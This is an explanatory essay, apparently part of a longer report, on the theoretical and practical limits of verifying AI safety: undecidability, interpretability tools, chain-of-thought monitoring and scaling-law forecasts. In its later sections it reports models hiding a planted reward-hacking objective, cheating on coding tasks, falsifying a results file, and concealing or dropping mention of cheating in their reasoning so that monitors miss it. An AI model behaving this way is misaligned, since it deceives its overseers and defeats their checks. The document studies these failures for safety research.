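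One version uses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. The program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture since 1742. Researchers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. When Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, it reached numbers above 2 million without opening the safe. To certify the program as safe, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

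Pérez-Acle studies rulebooks in which every verdict comes with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone can confirm this by running it for 5,000 steps. But watching a program can never confirm that it never will, because it might open the safe at the next step. Some programs that never open the safe can be proved safe, such as those with no instruction to open it. But no checkable rulebook can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

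He also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certifies only safe programs, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. In his tests, such programs were only about 940 characters longer than the code for checking certificates.

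For some rules, even violations are impossible to confirm in general. One of Pérez-Acle's rules requires a program to answer every customer eventually. A customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow, so waiting never proves that the program has broken the rule.

### All programs or one program

These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, but an engineer usually wants to know about one particular program. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from determining whether a particular program has a property. He adds that some traits people might want in a machine depend on how it is built and not only on what it computes, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

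An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports the reply. "Busy beavers" are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and no procedure can identify all of them. In 2016 the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had worked out whether about 40 programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases of that size and proved the record could not be beaten, although the general problem is still undecidable.

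The reply is weaker for agents that write code. A company may run only one model, but the model can write thousands of programs a day, so the gatekeeper needs a method that works on programs nobody has seen before. But the method only has to work on the programs the agent writes, which are a tiny part of all possible programs.

### Finite machines and time limits

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so 2^m steps are enough to see everything it will ever do. That is far too many steps to run in practice, since even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

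A time limit is more practical. If a program may run for only a million steps, the gatekeeper can run a copy in isolation for a million steps and see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle asks whether a cleverer gatekeeper could get the answer sooner by analysing the code. He shows that an always-correct one could not, with a program that works like this:

1. It runs the gatekeeper's checking procedure on its own code.
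2. If the verdict is "safe", it opens the safe.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing.

A checker that reaches its verdict in 1,000 steps leaves the program time to make that verdict wrong, unless the program reaches its own time limit first. An always-correct checker must therefore run for essentially the whole limit on at least one program, apart from a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to defeat it. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time, while the other seven, including one that simulated it for half the limit, were wrong every time.

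This result rules out checking a whole computer by brute force, since nobody can wait 2^300 steps. It matters much less when the limit is an hour, because many organisations could do a test run that long. However, a test run is less informative for an agent that uses websites, because the agent's behaviour depends on how the sites respond.

The gatekeeper could instead let the program run and block the forbidden act if the program attempts it. This requires no prediction, but the gatekeeper has to recognise the act. Software can easily recognise an attempt to open a particular file, but recognising that an email is part of a fraud is much harder.

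### Systems built from safe parts

Developers can also avoid having to check arbitrary systems by building ones that are safe by design. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose starting with parts already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This produces an unlimited number of systems that nobody has to check afterwards.

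The property developers can best guarantee is that a system will stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. A chatbot generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model repeatedly in a further loop, which needs its own cut-off.

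A system that always stops may still be harmful, but Melo and colleagues point out that another program can then check each of its outputs and replace any that fail with a harmless default. For example, if a network that estimates probabilities outputs 1.3, a filter can reduce it to 1, which is a valid probability but not necessarily an accurate one. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the checking program, which is much the same problem as writing a safety specification for a general-purpose agent. Safe systems may also become unsafe when combined, as the booksellers' pricing programs did.

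Developers could try to check a finished network instead, but this can take impossibly long. Melo and colleagues note that a checker could test every input, and that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

Better methods use the network's structure. In a common design, a node is on if its input is positive, and passes that input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once a checker has fixed which nodes are on and off, the remaining calculation is easy, but 300 nodes have up to 2^300 combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

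Their paper also showed why worst-case results can mislead. It presented a tool that ruled out most combinations without trying them. The tool verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such nodes each. This is only weak evidence about frontier models, which have millions of nodes.

### Refusing whatever cannot be checked

A gatekeeper that may refuse programs doesn't have to judge them all correctly. Pérez-Acle proves that it can do its job perfectly if some checkable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Suppose a company needs only programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these from their code, admit them and refuse everything else.

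Engineers already use this method. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, but a component called the eBPF verifier admits only those it can prove safe. A verifier of this kind would reject the Goldbach program, but few people would need to run it.

The gatekeeper also refuses some safe and useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny models of programs, using a crude rule that admitted a model only if the forbidden act appeared nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, so these figures do not show how many safe programs a gatekeeper must refuse.

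Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this approach would not work for superintelligence because the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, are too complex for a system that runs only verifiable programs. They may be right, but their argument is that safety would limit what the system could do, which doesn't prove that safety is impossible. The theorem doesn't show how much capability would be lost.

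### How rare the hard cases are

To find out how often a time-limited safety test misjudges ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it as safe if it had not performed the forbidden act by then. He then compared this result with the program's true status, established separately, for instance by showing that the program had stopped or begun to repeat itself.

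Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe ones performed the forbidden act within six steps. An eight-step test caught all the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24, the longest tested. For programs of that length, the share missed fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

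Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. However long he ran the test, it wrongly failed up to 0.37% of the programs that obeyed this rule. In the errors he examined, the program published the same endless report for both memos, but at different speeds. One copy was always ahead, so the reports looked different whenever the test stopped.

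Pérez-Acle concludes that the hard cases are "adversarial rather than typical". His results support this for random programs, but he doesn't claim that they show how AI agents behave. He also left out programs whose true status he could not establish, and hard cases are most likely to be among those.

A more important difference is that agents don't write programs at random. If training rewarded a model for getting programs past a gatekeeper, the model could learn to write the rare ones that the gatekeeper misclassifies, even if it had never learned any of these theorems. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

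### Systems that change themselves

The theorems so far concern programs that stay the same. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends them to systems that rewrite themselves. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for narrow systems that have stopped changing, but this does not follow from the well-established theorems he relies on.

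Part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns finite computers. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify a system for all possible finite hardware at once, but he accepts that the question is decidable for any one finite system. A data centre has a known amount of memory, so its owner doesn't need an answer that also covers every possible larger computer. His claim that even one finite system may take too long to check is more convincing, though his assumptions don't prove that it must take as long as he says.

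His main theorem, which follows from Rice's theorem, is that for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can tell for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety status. He then claims that no procedure can tell whether a system will still be safe after the change, even if people know it is safe now.

His own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the self-modification removes its answers to every input except 0. No program is safe after that change, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The difficulty in the theorem comes entirely from not knowing whether the program was safe before the change.

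A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe in the same sense. For example, a program that answers every question with its version number gives a different answer after each update, but it always gives one.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would itself need supervision. This argument would not apply to a simple proof-checker of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Gumbau Mezquita objects separately that proof-checking would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but any cautious system for approving actions would also block some safe ones.

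Other work on self-modification reaches less absolute conclusions. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. If the gate has a 1% chance of accepting a dangerous change each time, the chance that it accepts at least one in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). But if the chance is 1% the first time, a quarter of 1% the second time, a ninth of 1% the third time and so on, the total risk stays below 2% forever. The paper proves that becoming stricter in this way while continuing to accept improvements is impossible under some conditions and possible under others.

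*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software for running AI agents and a program that checked that nothing could bypass the software's main safety controls. The core safety properties held through every later release, even as the software gained new abilities. However, the check covered only a few precise properties of a limited model of the software, so it did not show that the agents would never cause harm.

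### What the theorems rule out and leave open

Together, the theorems rule out a checker that works on any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Developers could not comply with a law that required one. However, a law could require a checker that rejects any program it cannot verify, a time limit, or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions.

Pérez-Acle also concludes that a rule is easier to verify if it requires a program to do something visible than if it forbids something forever. For instance, a finite record can show that a program published a signed statement before it acted, but not that it will never leak a secret. Requiring the statement does not fully replace forbidding the leak, because a program could publish the statement and then leak the secret.

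The theorems give no probability that a real system will cause harm. They also apply to weak and powerful systems alike, so they cannot by themselves justify banning superintelligence while allowing ordinary software. The case for treating the two differently depends on how much damage each could do and how likely each is to work against its overseers.

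## Can a model's behaviour be explained faithfully?

Turing's theorem limits what a checker can establish about every possible program. Other theorems limit explanations, and they apply to models much like the ones companies already sell. One sets a minimum length for a complete explanation. Another shows that some popular explanation methods cannot reliably answer the questions people use them for. Only experiments can show how much researchers can learn by looking inside a model.

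### How long a complete explanation must be

Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang's *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (May 2026) uses information theory to prove that if the right answers to a task are complicated enough, no explanation of a model that performs the task well can be both complete and short.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

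Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the right answer. It is one divided by the probability the model assigns to that answer, so a probability of 1/8 means a perplexity of 8. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the prediction error in bits, which is 3 in this case. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 1 has a prediction error of 0 bits.

An explanation is completely faithful, in the paper's sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants. For any question, apart from a small logarithmic term:

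prediction error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer + c

All the quantities are in bits, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the question.

This is because anyone who has the explanation also has the model's probabilities, and can use them to design a code that gives likely answers short codewords, as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot. The codeword for the right answer then takes about as many bits as the model's prediction error. Together, the explanation and the codeword make a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

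An invented example, not from the paper, shows how long an explanation can get. Suppose a model has memorised a million people's passcodes, each made of six random digits, and someone asks for all of them at once. Each code carries about 20 bits of information, so the whole answer has a complexity of about 20 million bits. If the model gives the list without error, a complete explanation of its response must also be about 20 million bits long. At 7 bits per character, that is 2.9 million characters, which would take more than 40 hours to read at the average speed for English prose.

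A model's code and weights are a complete explanation of its behaviour, because anyone can run them, but they are too long for anyone to read. The paper calculates that a small model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. A person reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need 14 years to finish. Yampolskiy's compression argument supported the same conclusion, but the inequality also relates the length of the explanation to the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

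### What the theorem leaves open

The result is much weaker for a single short answer. If someone asks the model for one person's passcode, the right answer has only about 20 bits, so the inequality allows an explanation of about three characters. Even that minimum may not apply, because the paper gives no value for c, which could be larger than 20 bits. By the paper's definition, "It answers 482913 with certainty" would be a complete explanation, even though it leaves out how the model found the number and whether the model would reveal it to a thief.

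The definition covers what a model does, not why it does it. The paper points out that the same inequality applies to a model's inner workings if people count its internal states as output, but counting them makes a complete explanation longer and no easier to understand.

The theorem also depends on the right answers being complicated in real use. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the paper treats this as a hypothesis. The paper's evidence is that programs could not write good text until developers built very large models. That makes the hypothesis plausible for chatbots, but it would fail for any task that a short program could do well.

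Most importantly, the theorem does not cover partial explanations, which the paper leaves to future work. For example, the model with the passcodes might give the stored code for anyone on the list and make one up for anyone else. This one-sentence explanation leaves out all 20 million bits of passcodes, but a security officer would learn more from it than from the full list. The paper recommends that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use.

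### Scores that show which inputs mattered

Feature attribution is a common way to partly explain a model's output. It scores each input's contribution, so a lender might learn that an applicant's income added 0.3 to their rating and a missed payment took off 0.2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether people can use these scores to predict what would happen if an input changed.

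Their main theorem covers methods with two properties that researchers had regarded as strengths. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline cases. Second, if a model merely adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends on that input alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

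Suppose two lenders' models use income as their only input, and both rate an applicant with no income at 0 and an applicant earning £40,000 at 0.7. If the baseline is an applicant with no income, income's attribution score for the second applicant must be 0.7 in both models. But the first model's rating keeps rising above £40,000, while the second's peaks at £35,000 and then falls. The applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether a pay rise would help, although it would help with the first lender and hurt with the second.

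Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the class of possible models is rich enough to include such bends, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. In these cases, no test based only on the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Because this is a worst-case result, they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved individual inputs up and down by a tenth of their range, and compared the real effect on the output with the effect predicted from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to very small changes, sometimes did better on tables of data but not on images.

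These errors could have serious consequences. The paper describes a medical study that took scores close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. The lender could rerun the application with an income of £41,000, then £42,000, and so on. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. It proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and that scores for groups can succeed. Both papers therefore show the limits of a particular format for explanations, but do not rule out better formats.

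### The claim that an explainable model would be an expert system

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much broader claim that no set of rules can capture what makes large language models (LLMs) valuable. Cheng reasons that a full explanation of an LLM would give people a set of readable rules describing everything it did, and equates such a set with an expert system. Expert systems were popular in the 1980s, when engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. Cheng concludes that rules can't capture what makes LLMs valuable because expert systems are much weaker than LLMs.

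The argument fails in its comparison with expert systems. Those systems were weak because people had to think of the rules themselves. Rules extracted from a trained model would contain whatever the model had learned, including things no specialist could have put into words. The failures of the 1980s show that people could not write good enough rules by hand, but such rules may still exist.

Cheng's conclusion also depends on what "readable" means. A model's code and weights are a set of exact instructions, mostly to multiply and add numbers, and they perform exactly as well as the model. If people only need to be able to read each instruction, a full explanation exists and the conclusion is false. If they must be able to grasp the whole set, the argument suggests only that the set would be too long, which Suzuki and Wang establish more carefully.

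Cheng adds that separate rules can't describe quantities that all influence one another continuously. But language models run on digital computers, which store every quantity in a limited number of bits. Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model could not explain itself. But the theorem concerns what formal systems can prove, and programmers can write programs that print their own complete code.

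Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out only complete explanations, and Cheng accepts that partial ones are useful for safety. It would not show that every valuable ability is unexplainable. For example, writing a rhyming poem is hard to do with if-then rules, yet researchers have partly traced how one model does it.

### Breaking a network's activity into features

Researchers need meaningful units before they can trace a model's computation, and single nodes rarely have a clear meaning. For example, a network with only two nodes might represent "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "fish" as (−0.7, −0.7). The first node helps represent both cats and fish, so its value alone is misleading. Someone who knew the three patterns could still tell the animals apart, as long as the network didn't represent too many at once.

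A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for such patterns. It takes the activity of the model's nodes, converts it into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training reduces a total of this kind:

(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (combined strength of the active features)

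The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes each one easier to interpret but makes the rebuilt activity less accurate. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with 'it'".

The activity this method rebuilds never matches the original exactly, and the missing part could contain something important. The labels are also human guesses based on examples, so a feature labelled "Texas" might respond to something narrower, such as Texan law.

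### Tracing a single computation

A list of active features doesn't show which of them caused the output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, a related tool that learns to imitate what parts of the network compute instead of only describing their activity. They replaced those parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder that had 30 million features, producing a second model that behaved approximately like the first but was easier to follow.

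For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly every active feature influenced the others and the next word. They removed the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand and drew the rest as a diagram. Because the diagram describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

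In the poetry experiment, the researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". It had therefore chosen a rhyme in advance and built the line around it. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they investigated. For the others, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tool had missed the plan.

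Even successful explanations were simplified. When Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas contributed as described earlier, but so did a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The two routes operated together, so a description of only one would be incomplete.

The method fails on about three-quarters of prompts. It also does not explain how Claude produces its attention patterns, which move information from one word to another, because the substitute copies them from Claude. The researchers warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computations important for safety. They say that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

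### Searching for a planted objective

It is easier to trace how a model answers a known question than to discover that it has an objective nobody has mentioned. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of the harder task, the exercise that Amodei later cited. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. For example, it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It had also learned to hide this objective from users.

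Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

This is good evidence that outside investigators need more than chat access to a model. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data would not include such documents.

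Lindsey and colleagues traced the behaviour of a similar model and were surprised to find features for the biases active in every conversation, even conversations unrelated to them. The model often added an unwanted rhyme about poetry to the end of poems, because it had learned that reward models gave this higher scores. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that it would start the rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

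When the researchers asked the model for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but ordinary features for herbs and other ingredients contributed more. Training seemed to have created both a general objective of pleasing reward models and a direct habit of recommending chocolate, so an explanation that cited only the objective would have been true but incomplete.

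### Google DeepMind's more modest aims

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. The team had compared autoencoder-based methods with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A probe multiplies the activity of each node by a number, adds up the results and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set these numbers using labelled examples. The probe was more accurate on new kinds of message, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

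In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. They had come to doubt that researchers would fully reverse-engineer a large model, so they proposed starting from specific safety problems, using whatever method worked best, and measuring progress on tasks with a known answer.

This change fits the theorems, since none of them rules out an accurate answer to a narrow question. But a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. A company can use one to flag messages that resemble earlier harmful ones, but not to explain how the model will respond. The probe would probably also miss an objective that nobody had thought to include in its training examples.

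### Concepts that never reach the output

Anthropic kept looking for more general methods. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which explains the J-space that the company had demonstrated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The method needs no labels. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

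To find these patterns, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one text. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. At any point while the model is running, the lens gives a ranked list of words, most of which the model may never write.

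Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the lens had found an intermediate step that the model used.

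A larger experiment measured how well such replacements work. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then used a different method to obtain a fuller representation of each item, and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Replacing the J-space part worked in 59% of trials and replacing the rest worked in 5%, although the J-space part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in the representation.

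The J-space therefore matters a great deal for what the model can report, but it never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

Another experiment shows that an inspector could miss representations that control a model's behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the language somewhere the lens didn't reach, and that representation controlled its writing.

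### Signs of deception in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the planted objective of pleasing reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words as the model began to answer, even when the prompt was an ordinary multiplication problem. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the objective. An older method, which assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, found neither word in the model with the objective.

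They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They compared a clean version with three versions from successive stages of its training, using 40 ordinary requests for code. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in all three later versions but almost never did in the clean one. Training intended to make the model safer weakened the signal but didn't remove it. On prompts that had nothing to do with code, the lens showed no sign of deception in any version, so an inspector who tried only ordinary conversation would have found nothing.

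In both cases the researchers knew what they had planted and which words to count. An inspector with an unfamiliar model would have to decide which of thousands of word lists were suspicious. Some words are also ambiguous. During pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the model altered a results file to improve a score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign of what the model intended, but the word could also describe editing data, and a list of words can't show which meaning applies.

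The lens also has technical limits. It mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Claude can also partly control what the lens shows. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on one, but more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. It is reassuring that the instruction didn't suppress the concept completely, but nobody has ruled out that a model trained to hide its reasoning could do better.

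Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company has released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, so other researchers can check whether it works on other models.

### What models write about their own reasoning

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is much easier to read than the model's internal activity, and companies use it to look for misbehaviour. It is useful only if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

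In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

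The team also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote long justifications for the wrong answer instead.

Lindsey and colleagues saw how one such justification arose. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, and told it they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Its internal features showed that it worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine. It then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated it, so its written steps led to 4.

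The hint tests may understate how useful chains of thought are. A model can use a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to work out a complicated plan. Later in 2025, researchers at METR and Google DeepMind found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, the text usually revealed what the model was doing. A chain of thought could therefore be unreliable about small influences and still expose an elaborate plan to break into a computer.

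This protection depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence perfectly, while the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The calculation is trivial, but none of it appeared in the text. The more steps a model can perform this way, the fewer it has to write in its chain of thought.

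Training can also remove evidence of cheating from a model's chain of thought. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought caught far more cheating on programming tasks than watching only its actions. But when the company penalised the model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its most advanced model, had become harder to monitor. An inspection regime that relies on chains of thought could therefore lose its main source of evidence as models improve, even if nobody intends it.

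### Which questions researchers can answer from the inside

Researchers can now sometimes show that a particular concept helped produce a particular answer. The evidence is strongest when they change the concept inside the model and the answer changes as predicted, as it did with the spider and the ant. They can also detect some planted objectives, especially when they know roughly what to look for or can compare the model with a clean version. Both kinds of finding are faithful enough to be useful, but incomplete.

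Showing that a model has no dangerous objective is much harder. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and their method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7% (0.075 ÷ 0.975). A method that detected 90% of such objectives would reduce it to about 1%. Inspectors therefore need to know how often their method detects dangerous objectives in order to interpret its results.

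Researchers can estimate that rate in exercises with planted objectives, but nobody has measured it for objectives that arise by accident in a frontier model's ordinary training.

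## Can behaviour be predicted before deployment?

Developers who cannot rule out a dangerous objective by looking inside a model can still try to predict what the model will do. They can extrapolate from smaller models before training, and test the finished model before release. Extrapolation predicts the model's average error very well, but developers can infer little from average error about what the model will be able to do or how it will behave.

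### Forecasting the average error

Training reduces a model's loss, which for a language model is its average error in predicting text. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C can be the computing power, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and researchers estimate A and α from models they have already trained. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a version with no floor and put α at about 0.054 for efficient training. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or about 0.88. If a small model has a loss of 4.00, researchers can expect about 3.53 with ten times the computing power, 3.12 with a hundred times and 2.75 with a thousand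 times, before paying to train the larger models.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Other forecasts are less reliable. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models. Estimates were generally best when they came from models close in size to the model being predicted. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so several small models were sometimes a better guide than one large one.

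No theorem guarantees that the pattern will continue. Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to break down for models far larger than those they had studied, because two of their equations contradicted each other there. Forecasts also depend on the training method staying much the same. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024), for instance, assumes that developers spread the data evenly over the training run.

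### From average error to abilities

A model can acquire an important ability without much change in its loss. If one word in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, learning perfect arithmetic will barely lower the model's average loss. A correct forecast of the loss therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will be able to add, write a computer virus or deceive a user. The forecast also covers only pre-training, before developers use reinforcement learning to change how the model behaves.

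Researchers can try to forecast scores on particular tasks instead. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse. They trained a neural network on the records of earlier models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the method works only for tasks that somebody has already chosen and measured.

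The main dispute about predictability was once whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps were a "mirage" created by how researchers scored the tasks.

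For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). At 80% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A benchmark that counts only fully correct answers will show almost no progress and then a steep rise, even though the model has improved steadily. Researchers who scored each digit would have expected the rise.

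This explains some jumps but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that finer scoring smooths out some jumps while others persist. In some cases, whether a model learns an ability depends on the random numbers its training starts from. The larger problem for safety is that finer scoring helps only with abilities somebody has thought to measure.

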